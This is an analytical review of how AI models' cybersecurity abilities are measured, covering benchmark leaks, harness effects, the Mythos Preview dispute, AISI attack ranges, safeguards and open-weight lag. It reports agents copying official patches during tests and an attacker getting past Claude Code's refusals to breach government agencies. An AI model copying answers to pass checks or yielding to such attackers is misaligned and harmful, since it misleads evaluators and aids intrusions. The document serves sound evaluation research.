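An agent can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Le and colleagues documented several such cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the task was to fix a flaw in a Go package called xz, and the agent had web access, as it does by default. After reading the bug report, it immediately fetched four web pages, the last of which was the official patch. Its own patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test, and its final message cited the page it had copied from.

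The fix can also be in the project's version history, the record of every change to the code. The report of a bug in bluemonday, which removes dangerous content from web pages, mentioned a related earlier issue. The agent searched the history for that issue and found a change that contained the fix. A human developer would have done the same, so the evaluator is at fault for leaving the history in place.

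In a third case, the evaluators had stored the official patch in a folder where they told the agent to look for build instructions. The agent found a settings file that gave the patch's location, and its edits to PHP's source code were identical to the official ones.

Blocking web search isn't always enough, because an agent that can run commands may be able to download pages in other ways. The agents in the plugin study found published vulnerability reports during early trials, so the researchers told them not to browse. Le and colleagues recommend cutting off the network instead of relying on instructions.

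Other faults lower the score. Claude Code uses a smaller model to check whether each command is safe, but Le and colleagues' system had no connection to that model. Each check therefore delayed the agent by about 120 seconds, although the commands took a fraction of a second. The delays did not appear in the agent's records and were worst for large projects that needed many commands, where running out of time would look like a lack of ability. The conflicts over test files also lowered the score by causing correct patches to fail.

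These problems each affected from about 5% of cases in a full run (misplaced files) to 32% (conflicts over test files). Even 5% of 112 bugs is about six, the same as the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 on the PoC check. Repeating the test doesn't average these errors out, because leaks always raise the score and hidden delays always lower it. These errors can also favour one model over another, since some agents search the web or write their own tests more often.

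### Thirteen benchmarks and a checklist

Le and colleagues then looked for the same weaknesses in 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Five are used with language-model agents, five were built for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with no software for running tests. None of the five agent benchmarks deals with all nine of the factors that Le and colleagues examined. This table covers three of the factors:

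| Benchmark | Removes later fixes from the version history | States its time limits | Controls internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Mainly for Python tasks | Yes | Leaves it to the agent software |
| MultiSWE-bench | No | No | Leaves it to the agent software |
| Agentless | Partly | Yes | Limits the agent's actions |
| SEC-bench | No | No | No |
| PatchAgent | Partly | Yes | Limits the agent's tools |

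None of the 13 benchmarks blocks internet access at the network level. Four of the five built for older tools also keep the full version history. That was harmless when the tools couldn't read it, but researchers now reuse these benchmarks to test agents that can. The survey shows where leaks are possible but doesn't measure how much they changed any published score.

Le and colleagues ask evaluators to report five things:

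- the exact prompts, including any instructions for individual cases
- the tools the agent could use and what it could reach on the network
- where the source code came from and how the evaluator removed traces of the fix
- which checks a patch had to pass
- an analysis of the failures that separates wrong patches from timeouts and faults in the evaluation software

They also recommend keeping the official fix out of the agent's reach and reporting scores with and without extra help such as a PoC.

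The checklist would expose most of the reported leaks and scoring faults, but it has no item for the number of runs or a margin of error. Miller recommends reporting the number of tasks, the number of independent groups and the standard error next to each score, which would fill part of this gap.

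## What the same model does with more context, tools and attempts

Even a test with no leaks or scoring faults measures a model in only one set-up. The same model may do much better with clearer prompts, more code to read, tools or more attempts. This difference is called the elicitation gap. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

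Zero-shot security tests can leave a large gap between a model's measured performance and what it can do, because they usually give it little surrounding code, no way to run the program, a single attempt and a limited number of tokens. Some of the gap may also come from information that a model computes but doesn't express in its answer, since the probe separated vulnerable from patched code far better than the models' verdicts did.

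Benchmarks that supply different amounts of information are different tests. CyberGym asks an agent to produce an input that triggers a real flaw in a C or C++ project. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) explains that Level 0 leaves the agent to find the relevant entry point to the program, while Level 1 also supplies a description of the flaw. A CyberGym score means little unless the evaluator reports the level.

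### Why a zero-shot failure sets no upper limit

The share of tasks a model solves in one particular test can't be larger than the share it could solve in the best possible set-up. A zero-shot score of 10% shows that the model can solve at least about a tenth of the tasks, and the model may be able to solve others in a better set-up.

Even the lower bound depends on a sound test, because leaked answers, a lenient oracle or lucky guesses can push *s* above the model's real ability. Extra help can also lower a score, as retrieved security guidelines did for GPT-4o on CWEval, so an evaluator can't assume that the most elaborate set-up comes closest to *A*. A score that stays flat while skilled evaluators add context, tools and budget is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of a limit.

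### One model in three harnesses

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early measurement of how much the harness matters, tested agents on 200 CVEs in C and C++ projects. The best results were 18.0% for producing a PoC and 34.0% for patching. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at patching on PatchBench, though with different tasks and another harness. A successor, *SEC-bench Pro*, followed in 2026.

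The comparison between harnesses is still useful. Lee and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on the same 80 tasks. These are the shares of flaws patched:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 31.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 15.0% | 11.2% |
| o3-mini | 31.2% | 12.5% | 17.5% |

o3-mini nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent, but in OpenHands it solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude did. Testing the models only in OpenHands would have made o3-mini look much worse at repair.

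Small differences in this table mean little. Lee and colleagues ran o3-mini in SWE-agent five times and got an average of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so Claude's results in SWE-agent and OpenHands are effectively equal. The drop for o3-mini is harder to attribute to chance, but it is based on one OpenHands run.

Many of the failures had little to do with whether the model understood the flaw. In OpenHands, 62% of the failed attempts produced a patch in an incorrect format. In one case, the OpenHands agent changed about 7,000 lines, while the other two harnesses produced patches of under ten lines.

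### Larger budgets

An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests with far higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

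Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Each further gain of 5.4 points would take twice as many additional tokens as the last.

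McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Each model made five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and could keep submitting answers until one was right. All ten models were still improving at the limit, by this measure of growth:

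*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Each model made 355 runs, so it would need only two runs that first succeeded in the second half of the token budget to pass this threshold. A model can therefore count as "still improving" while improving very slowly.

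A larger token budget helps with some tasks much more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of general software repair, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. Extra tokens may affect patch writing more as they do SWE-Bench Pro than as they do the capture-the-flag tasks. McFadyen and colleagues add that scores may level off because of how the test is set up, such as a poor method of summarising earlier steps, rather than because of a limit in the model.

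Running out of tokens isn't always why a model fails. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some of its competitors.

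### Five web applications and four set-ups

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested models on single functions and on running web applications. They argue that general models aren't ready for security work and that the field needs specialised ones. They also build such models under the name SuperIntel, and further trained an open 80-billion-parameter model to produce one for attack and one for defence.

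The single-function test had 78 vulnerable functions and 72 safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 71 of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 26 safe ones. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 64 and flagged 11 safe ones, while the SuperIntel defence model caught 66 and flagged 7 safe ones. The defence model got six more answers right than Codex 5.3 out of 150, a difference that could easily be chance.

For the other test, Dahiya and colleagues wrote five web applications containing 118 flaws, compared with 22 in ZeroDayBench, another recent benchmark. The agent had ordinary user accounts but couldn't see the source code. Dahiya and colleagues ran Claude Code in four set-ups:

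| Set-up | Flaws found (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, with commands and web requests | 17 | 14% |
| The same, with a browser and a web-testing tool | 36 | 31% |
| The same tools, with a set testing procedure for each type of flaw | 83 | 70% |
| A fixed program that runs the tests and confirms the findings, without the extra tools | 68 | 58% |

These totals come from the results for each application. The abstract gives lower figures of 4–8% for the plain instruction and 10–19% with tools. The upper figures, 8% and 19%, match the results for just two of the applications (4 and 10 of 53 flaws), so the abstract may describe an earlier stage of the work.

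The jump from 36 to 83 is large, and both cases used the same tools. A tester who tried only the plain instruction would have seen about a fifth of what Claude Code could find. But Dahiya and colleagues wrote both the applications and the procedures, so the procedures may suit these flaws unusually well. They also report only one count per application and don't name the Claude model they used.

The results only weakly support specialised models, because the agent that found 83 flaws ran on a general model. In the fourth set-up, replacing Claude with the SuperIntel models gave similar counts. Dahiya and colleagues also generated some of the SuperIntel training data from benchmark targets, which would make a high score on those targets hard to interpret.

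The choice of model still mattered. With the same procedures and tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws, 35 fewer than Claude Code, and raised 45 false alarms. It did slightly better than Claude Code on the two smallest applications but much worse on the other three, where it tended to lose track of the procedure and test at random. The 35-flaw gap suggests that both methodology and scale matter, although Dahiya and colleagues conclude that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever".

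GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the procedures because it kept stopping on safety grounds. Refusals count as failures in the score, but they reflect the developer's policy and are weak evidence about whether the model could have found the flaw.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The same question of what to credit to the model and what to the set-up led to a public dispute in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the search for these flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a project's source code and a way to run the program, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each agent started from a different file, and the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws went first. Another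 agent then checked the reports.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, replied that much of this ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller or cheaper models the relevant code from two of Anthropic's published examples, in a single prompt and without tools. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

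Fort said explicitly that these tests did not involve searching a whole project. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search first, so the value lies more in the system than in the model. A reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. Fort tested six models three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and the patched code in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time. These false positives are the same weakness that paired tests reveal, and they make the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive.

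Critics also objected that recognising a flaw in a selected function is far easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) offers the most direct evidence. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, gave five models either the whole file or just the function containing the flaw, and ran each test eight times. This table shows how often three of the models named the right flaw as their main finding and explained at least part of how it works:

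| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, nearly all the difficulty was knowing where to look. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw when shown only the function containing it, but didn't explain the mechanism. Models seldom explained the OpenBSD flaw completely, even when shown only the relevant function. Semgrep adds that AISLE's prompts described how the flaw worked, which helped the models further.

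This supports the critics on what AISLE's experiment could show, but it doesn't establish how far Mythos Preview was ahead, because Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview in April and Anthropic didn't use a whole file with a simple prompt. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an agent that reviewed code in sections, and concludes that public models already had the capabilities in question.

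Anthropic's own comparison is more informative because all the models had the same set-up. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and reached the highest, full control of the program, in ten cases. The researchers work for Anthropic, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck, and it is clearest in exploiting flaws.

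### More findings or more money

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on both abilities. For exploit development, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models nearly equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

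Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. The number of flaws found depends on both ability and effort:

flaws found = flaws found per dollar × dollars spent.

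A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. An older model could have produced the whole increase if spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold and each dollar found as many flaws as before. Each extra dollar probably finds fewer flaws than the last, so spending would have to rise further. Without the spending figures, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more spending.

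The file-transfer tool curl is a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

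In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort said that people were confusing his small experiments with AISLE's full system, which had found six flaws in curl after the Mythos Preview scan. Those findings are evidence of what AISLE's system can do, but they can't be used to compare the models because the two searches also differed in tools, effort and the state of the code.

### Ninety-five known flaws and ten small models

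AISLE's larger follow-up test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), used 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small or inexpensive models ran in the same simple analyser, which looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings. A model got credit only if it identified the same code path, cause, conditions and impact as the CVE.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%) over four passes. Because the analyser stayed the same, the study shows which additions helped. Each model found about 12 to 20 more CVEs with four passes than with one. A generated briefing on the code's purpose and risks raised successes across the ten models only from 493 to 514 out of 950, and gave reviewers more findings to read. Two extra rounds of review and a final decision by another model raised successes only from 974 to 1,007 out of 1,900.

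Using several models also helped. Three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs in twelve passes for $66, while GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 in four passes for $128.

These tests went well beyond single functions, but they don't resolve the critics' main objection, because the analyser still didn't have to find the right part of a large project. For each CVE, it received between one and seven files, always including the vulnerable one, with a median of 911 lines in total. The median model also found only 31% of the CVEs in C, the language of the disputed operating-system flaws, compared with 81% in JavaScript.

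There are other reasons for caution. AI systems had already found every CVE in the set, so the set may favour flaws that such systems find easily. The CVEs were also public. The model that judged the answers came from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the researchers were affiliated with AISLE. The study measures only recall. The models produced three to four distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered, and Simecek and colleagues did not check whether the unmatched findings were real.

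### Which comparisons isolate the set-up

A comparison measures the elicitation gap only if the model stays the same while the set-up changes. Comparing two models fairly requires the reverse. Several of the best-known claims about Mythos Preview changed both:

| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up only | DeepSeek-V3 updating Java tests, alone and in the full system | 38.1% → 84.2% |
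| | o3-mini on SEC-bench, in OpenHands and in SWE-agent | 12.5% → 31.2% |
| | Claude Code on five web applications, with tools and then with a procedure | 31% → 70% |
| | Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw, with the whole file and with one function | 0 of 8 → 8 of 8 |
| Model only | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code with the same testing procedure | 41% and 70% |
| | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on 7,000 entry points, full control | 0 and 10 cases |
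| Both | Small models shown one function, and Mythos Preview searching whole projects | Not comparable |
| | AISLE's system and Mythos Preview on curl | 6 flaws and 1 |
| | Reported flaws before and after Mythos Preview, with more spending | Up 262% by May |

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) ranks models on 144 real access-control flaws. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), while Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. But Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many other types of flaw, and Semgrep scored it with a different method. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos. A harness effect that large could explain the whole difference between Mythos and Opus 5.

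The dispute over discovery would be easier to settle if someone ran Mythos Preview and an older model on the same unexamined projects, with the same harness and budget, then had experts count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Carlini and colleagues came closest with their test on 7,000 entry points, but they counted crashes and ran each model only once per entry point.

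## From benchmark scores to real-world cyber risk

Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same projects with the same budget would show which one finds more flaws. It wouldn't show how much damage either could help someone do. Getting from a benchmark score to harm takes four inferences, and each needs its own evidence:

| Inference | Evidence that would support it | What a code benchmark leaves out |
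|---|---|---|
| From a task score to ability under good conditions | Tests of the same model with better prompts, tools and budgets | Whole networks and long sequences of steps |
| From ability to added help for a particular attacker or defender | A trial that compares people working with and without the model | The user's skill, the model's safeguards, its cost, and the tools people already have |
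| From added help to success against a defended target | Exercises against a security team that is watching and responding | Detection, and how fast the target installs patches |
| From success to harm | Records of incidents and losses, with a way to estimate what would have happened without AI | The attacker's aims, and how well the victim recovers |

A high score can lead to little harm if any of these steps fails. A low score doesn't rule out harm either, because many attacks don't depend on finding flaws in code. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites figures showing that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of one security company's investigations. It also cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than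 on traditional ones. No test of detection, repair or secure coding would measure how much a model helps with writing such emails.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI builds cyber ranges because they resemble real attacks more closely than single tasks do. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

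Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The earlier version had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the improvement could be luck.

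Other models soon completed the range. By July, four publicly released closed models had done so, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST.) Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts.

"The Last Ones" is easier than a real network in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

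### "Zero Energy"

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. It has no planted route and simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had no login credentials and received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

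AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

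An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, figures that several headlines used. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, although passing a test and creating one are different tasks.

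Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed 12 times in a row only one time in 20.

AISI's caveats matter more than the sampling error. AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results show what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

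AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so in effect they started with a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can break in from outside, which "The Last Ones" didn't test either. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

Other features of the test could have made the attack harder than a real one. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so it offered fewer ways in. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

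### Why short tasks missed the jump

GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the short attack tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, yet AISI found the two models at opposite ends of the scale:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 51% | 52% |
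| AISI, "Zero Energy" | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Suppose an attack needs *k* steps in a row and the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of completing the attack is *p*^*k*. For a 32-step attack, that chance is 14% when *p* is 94% and 72% when *p* is 99%. A five-point gain on single steps, which many benchmarks could barely detect, makes the whole attack about five times as likely to succeed.

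Real attacks don't follow this formula closely. An agent can retry a failed step or take another route, and one very hard step can matter more than 30 easy ones. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A benchmark of short tasks with known solutions gives models little opportunity to work this way.

The evasion scores are relevant to the third inference, from added help to success against a defended target. GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, the ability that "Zero Energy" leaves out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a security team might have had time to notice the model and respond. But the model had little reason to be stealthy when nobody was watching, so the range can't show how it would behave against a team.

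Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. This may not conflict with AISI's result on a network it describes as hardened, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The meaning matters because OpenAI uses the word to define "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its safety framework. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. AISI says "Zero Energy" supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

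### Safeguards, and models without them

A safeguard can stop a capable model from helping an attacker. When OpenAI tested its models with prompts designed to get around their restrictions on cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better than Sol at attacking networks. A benchmark run with safeguards off would measure this increase in ability but not the higher refusal rate.

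Refusal rates don't directly measure protection, because a determined user can keep trying. CSIS describes someone who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code refused at first, but the attacker got past the refusals within 40 minutes. Tests of single requests also don't measure the effect of developers monitoring accounts and banning users.

None of this works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A developer also can't withdraw a model once people have copies. The time it takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare, and several groups have estimated it:

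| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

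The AISI figures are from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last row is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Each lag is the time between the releases of the open-weight model and a closed model that performed about as well. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's standing against other models depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that weren't public, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. On 285 hard capture-the-flag tasks, V4 Pro scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. On well-known science and mathematics tests, where every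 leading model scores over 90%, V4 Pro looked nearly as good as the others.

The same pattern appeared in 2025, when CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found that V3.1 was furthest behind the best US model on software engineering and cyber tasks.

The gap is even wider on long attacks. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, longer than the four to seven months AISI gives in its summary.

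A single lag in months can't fully describe how Kimi K3 compares with closed models. It completed "The Last Ones" once, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

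If a lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in May or June 2027. This is a rough guide at best, because AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the sudden gains that closed models made from April 2026 onwards.

Cost also affects who can use an ability, and how often. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That only helps if V4 Pro has some chance of success on each run, but a small chance may be enough against thousands of weakly defended targets.

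### Who gets the most help

The added help a model gives someone is often called uplift. It depends on what that person could already do, so the same model can help some people much more than others.

CSIS argues that attackers of moderate skill gain the most, citing an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike. Experts working for governments could already do most of what the models offer. Beginners often can't tell when a model's code is wrong. Groups in between can check the output but previously lacked the staff to work at scale. This is a plausible judgment based on observed attacks, not a measurement.

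The Mexican case shows why single incidents can't settle the question. One person breached nine agencies and directed every stage of the attack. CSIS concludes that the attacker achieved far more than they could have without AI. That may well be right, but nobody can observe what the same person would have done with ordinary tools.

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. Researchers recruit people of similar skill, give a random half access to the model, and give everyone the same target and time. The difference in success rates is the uplift for people of that skill level. The group without the model should have search engines and existing security tools, since real attackers do. Even a good study assumes that volunteers behave like attackers and that the practice target resembles a real one. Its results also go out of date quickly because new models appear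 every few months.

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, but its results are relevant because the models needed only a goal. If that held outside the range, the user's skill would matter much less, and the CSIS argument about beginners would be weaker. A beginner would still need access to such a model without its safeguards and a way to reach the target's network.

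### What incident counts can show

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers used software built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

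This is the best field evidence that AI is already changing attacks, and it is tempting to link it to the jump in scores since April. A simple breakdown of the count shows why that link is hard to make:

recorded AI-assisted incidents = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × share that investigators recognise as AI-assisted.

Suppose that 100 groups each try 20 targets and succeed 5% of the time, and that investigators recognise AI in half of the successful attacks. They would record 50 incidents. If a cheaper model lets each group try 40 targets, the count doubles to 100, even though the model is no better at attacking. The count would also rise from 50 to 100 if the attacks stayed the same but investigators recognised AI in every successful one.

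A benchmark score relates mainly to the success rate of attacks. Prices affect the number of attempts, while safeguards and open-weight releases affect how many attackers can use a model. All of these changed during 2026, as did the attack software and the attention investigators gave to AI. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models without knowing which model was used in each incident.

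Earlier figures have the same problem. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. A count like this can rise just because groups that were already active start using AI.

The NCSC's findings may even suggest that real attacks rely on different abilities from those the hardest tests measure. "Zero Energy" required original research against a well-designed network, while the attackers the NCSC describes were exploiting old, known weaknesses. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the later statement if attackers were mostly using AI to search for familiar mistakes.

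A risk model would have to estimate every term in the breakdown except the last, then multiply by the average loss per successful attack. To use a benchmark score as an input, it would also have to assume how the score translates into a success rate against real targets and how quickly defenders adapt. Those assumptions could easily affect the result more than the score does. OpenAI's Critical threshold avoids this problem by defining a level of ability without estimating how many people could use it or what they would do.

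### Early warning or poor predictor

There is a good case for treating benchmarks as an early warning. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April, an open-weight model did so in July, and the NCSC saw more AI-assisted attacks from September. An organisation that acted on the April result would have had five months to fix basic weaknesses. Governments responded to such signals. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. After the "Zero Energy" result, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes their risk calculation.

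An early warning is useful if it shows that something has become possible before it becomes common, even if it can't predict the number of incidents. The events of 2026 fit this pattern, but they are only one case, and the attacks that followed may not have needed the ability shown on the range.

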